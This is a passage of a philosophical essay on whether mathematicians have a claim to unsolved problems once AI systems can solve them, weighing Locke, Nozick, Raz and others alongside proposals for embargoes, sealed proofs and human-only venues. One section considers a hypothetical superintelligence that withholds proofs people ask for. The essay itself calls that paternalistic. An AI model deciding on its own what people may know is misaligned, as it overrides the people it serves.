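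Raz also denies that there is a right to autonomy as such. A person can live autonomously only in a culture that offers good options, and a whole society has to keep such a culture going. Raz thinks one person's interest isn't enough to justify imposing such demanding duties on so many people. He thinks governments should still promote autonomy and may judge which options are valuable in doing so. But if Raz is right, a government could fail badly in this duty without wronging any particular mathematician.

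### Leaving enough and as good

John Locke's theory of property suggests a different argument, which bases the claim on what others have taken rather than on how much anyone wants it. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that someone who mixes her labour with unowned things can make them her own if she leaves "enough, and as good" for others. For example, nobody can complain when a man takes a long drink from a river, because a whole river of the same water is left.

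If open problems are as plentiful as the water in Locke's river, no mathematician can complain when a machine solves some of them. But if Terence Tao is right that the good ones can run out, a company that used them up might seem to break Locke's condition that people leave "enough, and as good" for others.

But the condition is about taking things as property, and a company that publishes a proof doesn't own the theorem. Anyone can use it, including the mathematician. She has lost the chance to prove it first, but that chance never belonged to the company. Besides, every discovery takes away a chance to be first, as Euclid's proofs did for everyone who came after him.

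Nozick's argument about land also answers the objection that Euclid left plenty of other problems to solve, whereas a superintelligence wouldn't. He discusses a strict reading of Locke, on which it is wrong to take something if others then lose the opportunity to take things for themselves. He shows that when the supply is limited, this rule forbids taking anything, and the same is true of problems. Suppose there is a last good problem. Whoever solves it leaves the next person with none, so no one may solve it. But then whoever solves the problem before it leaves the next person with nothing she may solve, so no one may solve that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier problem, back to the first theorem anyone proved, so a rule meant to protect discovery would forbid all of it.

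Nozick prefers a weaker condition, that people must not end up worse off because they can no longer freely use what they could use before. He doesn't count having fewer opportunities to acquire things or facing a new competitor. A company that published the answers would easily meet this condition, since people would have more to use than before. He applies the same idea to a medical researcher who synthesises a new treatment and sells it only on their own terms. This doesn't make anyone worse off in the relevant way, because other people can still get the same chemicals.

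Nozick also notes that once an invention is public, other people are much less likely to invent it independently, and it becomes hard to tell whether they did. He concludes that patents should last only about as long as someone else would have taken to make the invention, and that an independent inventor should be free to use and sell her own version. Clara, who proved Ruth's theorem a month later, would keep the right to use her own proof, but Nozick never suggests that Ruth should have waited for her.

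Locke's condition would be a better basis for a complaint if companies withheld the answers or used patents to stop people from working on them. A mathematician who had to pay a company before she could publish her own proof would have lost a freedom, and we could explain why that was wrong without a theory of achievement.

### Losing a race, and losing every race

The simplest objection to a right to take part in science is that being beaten to a discovery has never been a wrong. H. L. A. Hart's *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) describes two people who both notice a ten-dollar bill in the road. Each has a right to pick it up, in the sense that neither has a duty to let the other have it. The right to try to prove a conjecture seems to be of this kind. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty* (1859) about people who lose out in competitive examinations or overcrowded professions.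 They suffer a real loss, but society recognises no right to be spared it, as long as nobody cheated.

The best reply is that losing one competition is different from losing the chance to compete at all. Mill's disappointed candidate can sit another examination, and a mathematician who lost to a rival could once find another problem. Competition also benefits people partly because most can hope to win sometimes. When machines win every time, people no longer have that reason to accept their losses.

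This reply shows that tradition doesn't settle the question, because nobody before 2026 had to ask whether a whole field could lose to one competitor. But it doesn't provide the missing duty. Electric light ended most of the candle trade, and candle-makers lost far more than one customer, but people who switched to light bulbs did them no wrong. The mathematicians' case is stronger only if discovery is more important than making candles, so the argument again depends on how weighty the interest is.

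### Who owns a question?

Another objection is that people could have a claim to an open problem only if they owned it, and nobody owns a question. The reply is that people often have claims over things they don't own. Villagers may have a right to use a path across a farmer's field, and the farmer would wrong them by blocking it. Mathematicians could similarly have a claim to use a stock of open problems that belongs to no one.

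But the villagers' right comes from a law, an agreement or a custom that the farmer is expected to know about. Mathematicians do have customs about open problems, such as not stealing a colleague's unpublished idea. But no custom requires everyone to leave a public conjecture alone, and for centuries the custom was that anyone could try to settle one. A profession or a government could make a new rule, and then anyone who had accepted it might wrong others by breaking it. Because that claim would come from the new rule, it couldn't support a complaint about what companies did before the rule existed.

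### Who would owe the duty

If people had a claim to some chance of discovery, somebody would have to owe it to them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that this is a serious difficulty for rights to goods and services, because nobody can say who has violated such a right until someone has the job of providing the good or service. A right not to be assaulted doesn't have this problem, because everyone has the duty not to assault people.

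AI developers are the obvious candidates to bear the duty, since they choose which problems their models work on. But no company can solve everything, and one that held back would achieve little if its rivals or customers solved the same problems. Under the UN's guiding principles on business, companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights, as Xanthaki notes. That responsibility would clearly rule out stealing a mathematician's drafts, but it is much less clear that it would rule out publishing a correct proof.

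States are better candidates, because they can make rules for every company and pay for schools and universities. They are also the parties to the treaty, and the committee says they must prevent private bodies from interfering with people's right to take part in science. The International Science Council's *The Right to Participate in and Benefit from Science* (2024) similarly makes governments responsible for creating and sustaining people's opportunities to use this right. But the treaty only requires states to work towards fully realising the right, using the resources they have. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

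The AI itself could owe duties only if it could act on reasons, which Karlan thinks is possible in principle. Even then, if a company told it to solve a problem, the company would usually be to blame. If a superintelligence chose its own problems, people might reasonably want it to consider how its answers would affect them. But it could hardly have a duty not to know things that it would work out in passing. At most it would have a duty not to announce them, which it would need to weigh against the interests of anyone who wanted the answer.

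O'Neill's difficulty doesn't rule out a right to take part in science, because a claim can be a reason to give somebody the job of meeting it. Children plausibly had a claim to some education before governments set up public schools, and that was a good reason to set them up. The example also shows that there are limits to what such claims can reasonably demand, since a child can claim a decent education but not a particular teacher, and the government can decide how to provide it.

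### Whose achievement counts

Cuba's delegate pointed out in 1948 that not everyone is gifted enough to contribute to science, and a modern critic might add that a right to discovery would serve a scholarly minority. If a society kept problems unsolved for the sake of mathematicians, everyone else would go without the answers so that a few people could live as they prefer. Perfectionists can accept this more easily than Rawls, who thinks a just state may not force some people to support others' higher culture just because that culture is excellent.

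The best reply is that people don't have to be professionals to do science. The committee includes "citizen science", meaning research by ordinary people. Xanthaki's *Right to participate in science* (2024) gives the example of farmers who observe their crops, experiment and improve their methods instead of just following a manual. She makes the same argument about art in Global Issues' *Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (2026), where she says AI must not limit the rights of "anyone who wants to take part in artistic life", not only artists.

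This is a good answer to the charge of élitism, but it changes the claim, because a right that covers more people has less to do with famous unsolved problems. A farmer who wants to know which beans grow best in her own field doesn't need the Riemann hypothesis to stay unsolved. She needs land, time, some education and the freedom to try things, and a superintelligence might help her with all of them.

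### Which claim survives

A claim against interference is the easiest to defend, because it places little burden on other people and clearly applies to everyone. Under it, nobody may stop a person from studying, thinking or publishing, or take her unpublished work, without a very good reason. It would also protect someone who wanted to work without AI. But a superintelligence could publish every answer without violating it.

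A claim to worthwhile options in general is less secure, because Raz may be right that one person's interest can't put a whole society under a duty to her. Still, governments have a strong reason to make sure that people can learn difficult things and use what they learn. Once a government provides such opportunities, each person has a claim to fair access to them. If machines made all the discoveries, this claim would support good teachers, open explanations of the machines' results, and time and money for people who wanted to do research themselves, but it wouldn't require anyone to leave a question unanswered.

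The claim to unsolved problems is the weakest of the three. Its supporters have to show that discovering something new matters so much more than rediscovering it that other people must leave a question unanswered, and nothing in Rawls, Raz or Locke shows this. A person could still acquire such a claim in an ordinary way, such as through a promise. If a company promised a doctoral student that it would leave her thesis problem alone for three years, it would wrong her by publishing a proof in the second. Another company that had promised her nothing could publish the same proof without wronging her, although she would lose just as much.

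## Proposals to keep some problems for humans

A reserve would set problems aside for humans. A small one might be an AI company's promise not to work on a doctoral student's thesis problem for three years. Larger ones would keep machines out of a whole field, or keep their results secret, so that people could go on looking for answers. In the autumn of 2026 mathematicians suggested many ways to protect their subject from AI companies, but hardly any of them asked for a reserve. Most wanted to change what earns credit and leave machines free to solve whatever they can.

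### Credit for the explanation

In September Terence Tao proposed labelling some open problems "analysis-required". Anyone could still use any tool on these problems, but credit would go mainly to whoever explained why the answer is right and what it leads to. Tao (2026) had warned on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that a solution produced mainly by AI could contaminate the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Two days later he suggested that AI companies compete to be first with a new insight rather than a solution. He and 24 other Fields Medallists then complained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that companies were harming the subject by using its problems as a benchmark.

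Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes something similar for academic careers. He wants universities to give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given to new proofs. Mathematicians call an argument motivated when a reader can see why anyone would think of each step. Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks committees in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* to use this year's job advertisements to name the activities they expect to stay valuable as AI improves. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, argues that starting there is practical because mathematicians have far more control over hiring, publishing and training than over trillion-dollar companies.

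AGMAI, the advisory group that OpenAI consulted, recommends that a company releasing proofs nobody understands should fund the people who work them out. The money would go through existing non-profit institutions, so that the company doesn't choose who gets it. AGMAI also recommends that the company publish its prompts and costs, and say how many comparable problems its models failed to solve. Mathematicians could use the number of failures to guess which problems are still worth a person's time.

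All of this depends on machines explaining things badly, which may not last. Calegari calls the October papers "atrociously written", but the advisory group thought a company could already improve such papers a good deal by prompting a model to rewrite them. A superintelligence would presumably explain its proofs better than any human, so it would earn the credit for analysis too. The label would still protect people if the credit went to a person for what she can explain herself, at a blackboard, to colleagues who interrupt. But that rule would only limit who gets credit, and machines would be as free as ever to solve the problem.

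### Locked files

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, one of them a Fields Medallist, gave AI systems a week to solve a set of problems, one from each mathematician's own research. They called this small test First Proof. The problems were lemmas too minor to publish separately. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* explains that the mathematicians had already proved the results and posted the proofs online in encrypted form, to unlock just before midnight on 13 February. The encryption kept models from finding the answers online.

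The answers were easy to keep secret because only the authors had the proofs, few other people were working on the same lemmas, and the secret only had to last a week. The organisers had more trouble judging how much of the submitted work came from AI. The rules barred human mathematical help, but OpenAI's entry involved feedback from human experts.

The same method could keep a machine's answer from people who want to find it themselves. Suppose a company's model proves the conjecture our mathematician has worked on for ten years. The company publishes a dated, encrypted copy of the proof, which secures its credit, and gives the key to a learned society. The society releases the key after five years. Until then, it gives the proof to anyone who asks for it and promises not to pass it on. Our mathematician doesn't ask for the proof and keeps working on the conjecture.

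She has still lost something, because she can't be the first to know the answer, and the news that a proof exists is already a hint. The arrangement also gets weaker with every person who uses it, since one careless message could end it for everyone. A spoiler warning on an openly published proof would be much simpler. It would protect a person who wanted to work unaided, provided her friends were tactful, but nobody could be first any more.

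Mathematicians faced a real case of sealed answers in September, and they disliked it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) asked what OpenAI should do with its unreleased results and, drawing on more than 600 replies, called for their prompt release. A "clear plurality" of respondents, but less than a majority, supported the recommendations, and people who reply to such requests may not be typical. The respondents were also judging one company's secrecy, and might have felt differently about a scheme that mathematicians ran themselves.

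### Embargoes and reserved fields

Another possibility is to stop machines from solving the problem. Tasmin Chu, in *Mathematicians need to act*, argues that for now it is unethical to ask a language model to prove a new theorem. In the longer run she would let each field decide. In her example, 60 per cent of the mathematicians in a field want to use AI on its most famous conjecture, so they go ahead together, much as astronomers pool their money to build a telescope. She admits that on some conjectures she might be in the other 40 per cent. A field could also vote against using AI, which would reserve the conjecture for humans.

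If two mathematicians are working on the same statement and one finishes first, nobody has done anything wrong. Chu thinks people should avoid getting the proof from a language model and publishing it in that situation, but she admits she isn't sure that any coherent moral theory would separate the two cases. A field can adopt a rule without such a theory. Many professions have customs about poaching that nobody could derive from first principles, and members follow them because everyone is better off.

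A time-limited embargo could leave almost everyone better off by giving mathematicians less reason to keep their ideas secret. Chu is working on a proof with a fairly clear strategy. If she described it to another mathematician, that person would need three to six months and about 70 pages to write it up, and colleagues would disapprove of taking her idea. She estimates that a leading AI model could do it for about $200, so she has a reason to keep quiet. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, reports that some colleagues no longer post their papers on the usual public server and some trainees rush papers out for fear that somebody will carry out their plans first. He now tells his own students to be careful about what they share.

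Auffinger looks to biology for a remedy. During the Human Genome Project, researchers agreed on rules, the Bermuda Principles, for releasing DNA sequences to the public quickly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement tried to balance that openness with proper recognition for the people who produced the data, and gave duties to data users and funding agencies as well. He doesn't know what the equivalent for mathematics would be. One version might give anyone who publishes a strategy two years to complete it before others run a model on it. The public would get the idea early, and the rule would give some protection to the ideas of younger mathematicians, which Buckmaster thinks older mathematicians have a responsibility to protect.

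Such reserves make more sense for modest problems than for famous ones. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, so ten more years without machines would probably have ended with no proof. A doctoral student has a decent chance of solving her problem in the time she has. One commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog complained that a result in OpenAI's August batch used a well-known method and would have been an excellent training project for a student, but "was eaten up by an AI company instead". Chu also thinks the problems that suit AI best are the ones doctoral students learn from. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom she cites, suggests that if the standard for a thesis became proving something with AI that AI can't prove alone, students might find it easier to meet than the old one.

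### Rooms without machines

A summer camp can exclude machines without asking anyone else to do the same. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson describes teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds at Epsilon Camp, with whiteboards, pencils, protractors and hardly any computers. AI can already do nearly all of the camp's puzzles better than any human, and the children know it. He says the camp runs in "conscious defiance" of that.

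Adults could do the same. Etingof and Gerovitch want the profession to respect "AI-vegan" mathematicians, who choose not to use AI. The talks and oral exams they recommend for hiring would suit these mathematicians, because listeners can easily see who is doing the thinking. A human-only journal would be much harder to run. Nobody can watch an author for the two years it takes to write a paper, so the editors would have to trust that she hadn't used AI.

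Contests avoid this difficulty because they happen in one place. Organisers could write new problems, seal the solutions as First Proof did, and put fifty mathematicians in a building for a week without their phones. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss the comparison with chess and Go that many people made after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Big chess tournaments provide a useful model because their broadcasts show viewers the engine's assessment of each position while the players have to manage without it.

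Some of the new venues don't exclude machines. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, invites people, especially students and early-career researchers, to a shared list of open problems in applied mathematics, and hopes they will explore the problems together. Each problem comes with a precise statement, the reasons for caring about it and references. But the list is public, so a company could run its model on all the problems overnight.

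### A superintelligence that holds back

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) criticises the Culture, a galactic society run by superintelligent machines called Minds in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its humans live for centuries in complete comfort. Those who want to matter try to join the organisation that intervenes in less advanced civilisations, but even there the Minds do most of the important thinking. Yudkowsky objects that the humans have become minor characters in their own story. He would prefer that people not create superintelligences that are persons, at least until humanity has had time to grow up, because a machine that isn't a person could stay in the background and leave the main roles to humans.

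In Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony as good as his. When it says it could, he asks why he should write one. The Mind answers that he would have the feeling of achievement, and that his listeners would know one of their own kind had written it. This is a good answer for a composer but helps a mathematician less, since few people who use a theorem care who proved it.

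In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky describes how a superintelligence might leave people more room to run their own lives. He compares this to the way judges follow precedent, even where a fresh decision might be slightly fairer, partly so that people know what to expect and can plan. A machine that arranged every detail of a woman's life for the best would leave her nothing to plan. He suggests that it could instead improve the background conditions everyone lives under, keep them stable and predictable, and otherwise stay out of individual lives. People would then shape their own futures under them, as they now do under the laws of nature.

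Such a machine wouldn't have to withhold cures. A world without malaria deaths can be as stable and predictable as one with hundreds of thousands of them, and people can plan their lives better in it. The machine might decline to volunteer the proof of a conjecture that someone enjoyed working on. But if it also refused when people asked for the proof, it would be deciding what they were allowed to know. Yudkowsky's idea is more attractive if the people who live under the rules can change them.

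### A million lives or a hundredth of one

How much people would sacrifice for a reserve depends greatly on which problems it contains. Take a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, and suppose that a machine could find a complete cure today and that everyone would get it. Reserving the disease for human researchers for ten years would lead to up to a million deaths that the cure would have prevented. If the researchers succeeded after six years, the number would be 600,000. Clinical trials wouldn't reduce these numbers, because they would have to follow the discovery whenever it came, so any delay in finding the cure would delay its use by the same amount.

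More cautious assumptions lower the figure but don't make it tolerable. If the machine had only one chance in a hundred of finding the cure, the expected toll would still be 10,000 deaths. If the reserve had preserved the sense of purpose of 500 researchers, that would be 20 deaths per researcher, or 2,000 under the first set of assumptions.

Suppose a question in pure number theory were reserved for the same ten years, and there were one chance in 100,000 that having the answer a decade earlier would save 1,000 lives. The expected loss would be a hundredth of a life. These numbers are invented and the odds are debatable, but even if the chance were a thousand times higher, the expected loss would be ten lives, while reserving the disease could mean a million deaths.

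Chu reaches the same conclusion through an example from her friend Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. If an AI tool lets a doctor diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately, the doctor ought to use it. An artist who could use AI to finish a commission in a day instead of a week has no clear obligation to do so. Chu thinks most pure mathematicians are more like the artist.

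Aaronson wonders whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP "if the price were to destroy those human practices forever", meaning mathematics and science as things that adults pass on to curious children. It is hard to imagine refusing a cure for a disease on those grounds, but the question is much closer for P versus NP. Most experts already believe that P and NP are different, so a bare proof would confirm what they expect, while the end of the practice would affect every later generation. Aaronson isn't asking companies to hold back, though, and someone can regret what a result does to a tradition without believing that there was a duty to leave the problem unsolved.

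He may also not have to choose, since the children at Epsilon Camp were carrying on the practice in the same weeks that OpenAI's model was solving ten open problems.

### Theorems nobody can use yet

The odds for the number theory question were guesswork, and people have been badly wrong about which mathematics will prove useful. In 1940 G. H. Hardy, a leading number theorist of his time, took some pride in how useless his subject was. In 1977 three researchers based an encryption system on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and much of the world's online commerce came to depend on it. Auffinger notes that topologists studied knots for decades before biologists used their theory to understand how enzymes untangle DNA.

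People also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much a problem matters in practice. Tao says that solving a problem about the equations of fluid flow, which sounds important to engineers, would not radically change how anyone models the weather or the climate, because people already know from experience what their computer simulations can and can't do.

An escape clause would deal with some of this by ending the reserve as soon as anyone showed a serious practical need for the answer. If the answer was already known but sealed, releasing it would take a few days. If no machine had tried the problem, someone would have to set one to work on it, and OpenAI's agents took 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. Reserving a question that wrongly seemed useless would therefore do little harm.

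But people have to notice when they need a locked answer. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack a crucial piece of understanding can't work out what to ask for. He is explaining why bare answers from machines aren't enough, but his argument also counts against locking answers away, because an engineer can't request a theorem if she doesn't know it would help her.

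The trustees could reduce this risk by publishing the statement of the theorem and sealing only its proof. Engineers could then rely on the result, and people could still look for the proof. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to convince someone that a proof exists without revealing it, so nobody would have to trust the company, although doing this for a proof as long as that of the Riemann hypothesis could take a great deal of computation. This wouldn't work for every problem. When the answer is a counterexample short enough for a social media post, as with the Jacobian conjecture, knowing that one exists gives away much of the puzzle, though people would still have to find it.

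### Who agreed to wait?

It is paternalistic to withhold an answer from an adult who wants it because looking for it will do her good. A superintelligence that did this to everybody would be treating all of humanity like children. This objection is weaker if she chose the restriction herself, as people do when they lock away their phones to work. The Leiden Declaration, as quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, lets mathematicians decide "whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence" in their research.

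One reason to hold back an answer is to protect people who don't want to hear it. A cinema can reasonably ask someone not to shout a film's ending in the queue, because that spoils it for everybody, but it couldn't reasonably stop her from reading the ending at home. For the same reason, a rule against spreading answers to people who don't want them is easier to defend than a rule against getting answers for oneself.

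People who are simply curious have the strongest complaint. A retired teacher of 82 who has wondered about the twin prime conjecture since she was a girl may want to know the answer before she dies. A ten-year embargo would make her wait so that somebody else could have the pleasure of finding out. The field's vote for the embargo would do little to reassure her, because she isn't a member. Disclosure on request would satisfy her, but an embargo on machines would not, because there would be no answer to give her. Chu's vote has the same weakness, as it can bind mathematicians who agree to take part but not physicists, patients or retired teachers outside the field.

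Others object that keeping problems for humans would be a pretence, because mathematicians would be needed only because machines had been barred from solving what they could easily solve. In *Letter to young mathematicians*, Slijepcevic (2026), who runs a company and teaches at the University of Zagreb, sees "an instinct to turn the clock back" in the recent declarations. That is a little unfair to the declarations, which are mostly about how companies behave, but it would be a reasonable criticism of a reserve of problems for humans.

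The strength of the objection depends on what the people inside the reserve want. If they want others to need them, a reserve can't really meet that want, and they would have to avoid thinking about why the problem was still open. If they want to find something out for themselves, they can know all the facts and not mind, as Suits's William Seeker does with his game and the children do at the camp.

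Some of Ranade's students lost their motivation once they knew that a model could do the work. Ranade remembers that when she was a student nobody could quickly look up the answers, so she and her friends had to struggle together, and after years of this they came to love it. Very few people would choose that struggle on their own when they could just ask a model for the answer. It is easier in a group that has agreed on the rules. This is a reason to hold camps, exams and workshops without machines, but it gives little reason to leave the world's open problems to humans.

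### One defector is enough

Tao thinks banning AI from mathematics is technically infeasible. In his lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026), he points out that anyone with enough computing power and access to a leading model can now solve many open problems once thought difficult, increasingly often without any expertise. Chu wants regulation but expects OpenAI and its competitors to keep proving theorems anyway.

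A large reserve would be fragile. Suppose ten companies agree to leave a famous conjecture alone for ten years, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in any given year. The chance that all ten keep it for the whole period is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Companies might be more reliable if they risked a heavy fine, but solving a famous problem is very good publicity, and the temptation grows with the problem's fame.

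Rules like those of a sport work much better, because they bind only the people who enter. A contest in a building without phones can carry on even if someone in another country asks a machine for the answer. Such rules also avoid the charges of paternalism and pretence, since nobody has to compete and both the competitors and the audience know what the machines can do. But they can't give anyone a discovery that is new to the world.

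Tao is more hopeful in his slides about the supply of problems, because most of those at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing. For now, mathematicians still have problems to work on without any agreement to set some aside for them. A superintelligence would shrink this supply, perhaps until the only problems left were too hard for people as well.

Small private reserves are more likely to last than famous ones. If only two companies know about a student's thesis problem, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of breaking its promise, she has a 94 per cent chance of getting her three years to work on it. Other people have little reason to ask a machine about a problem they have never heard of. But she has to be careful whom she tells, and Auffinger hoped to avoid that secrecy.
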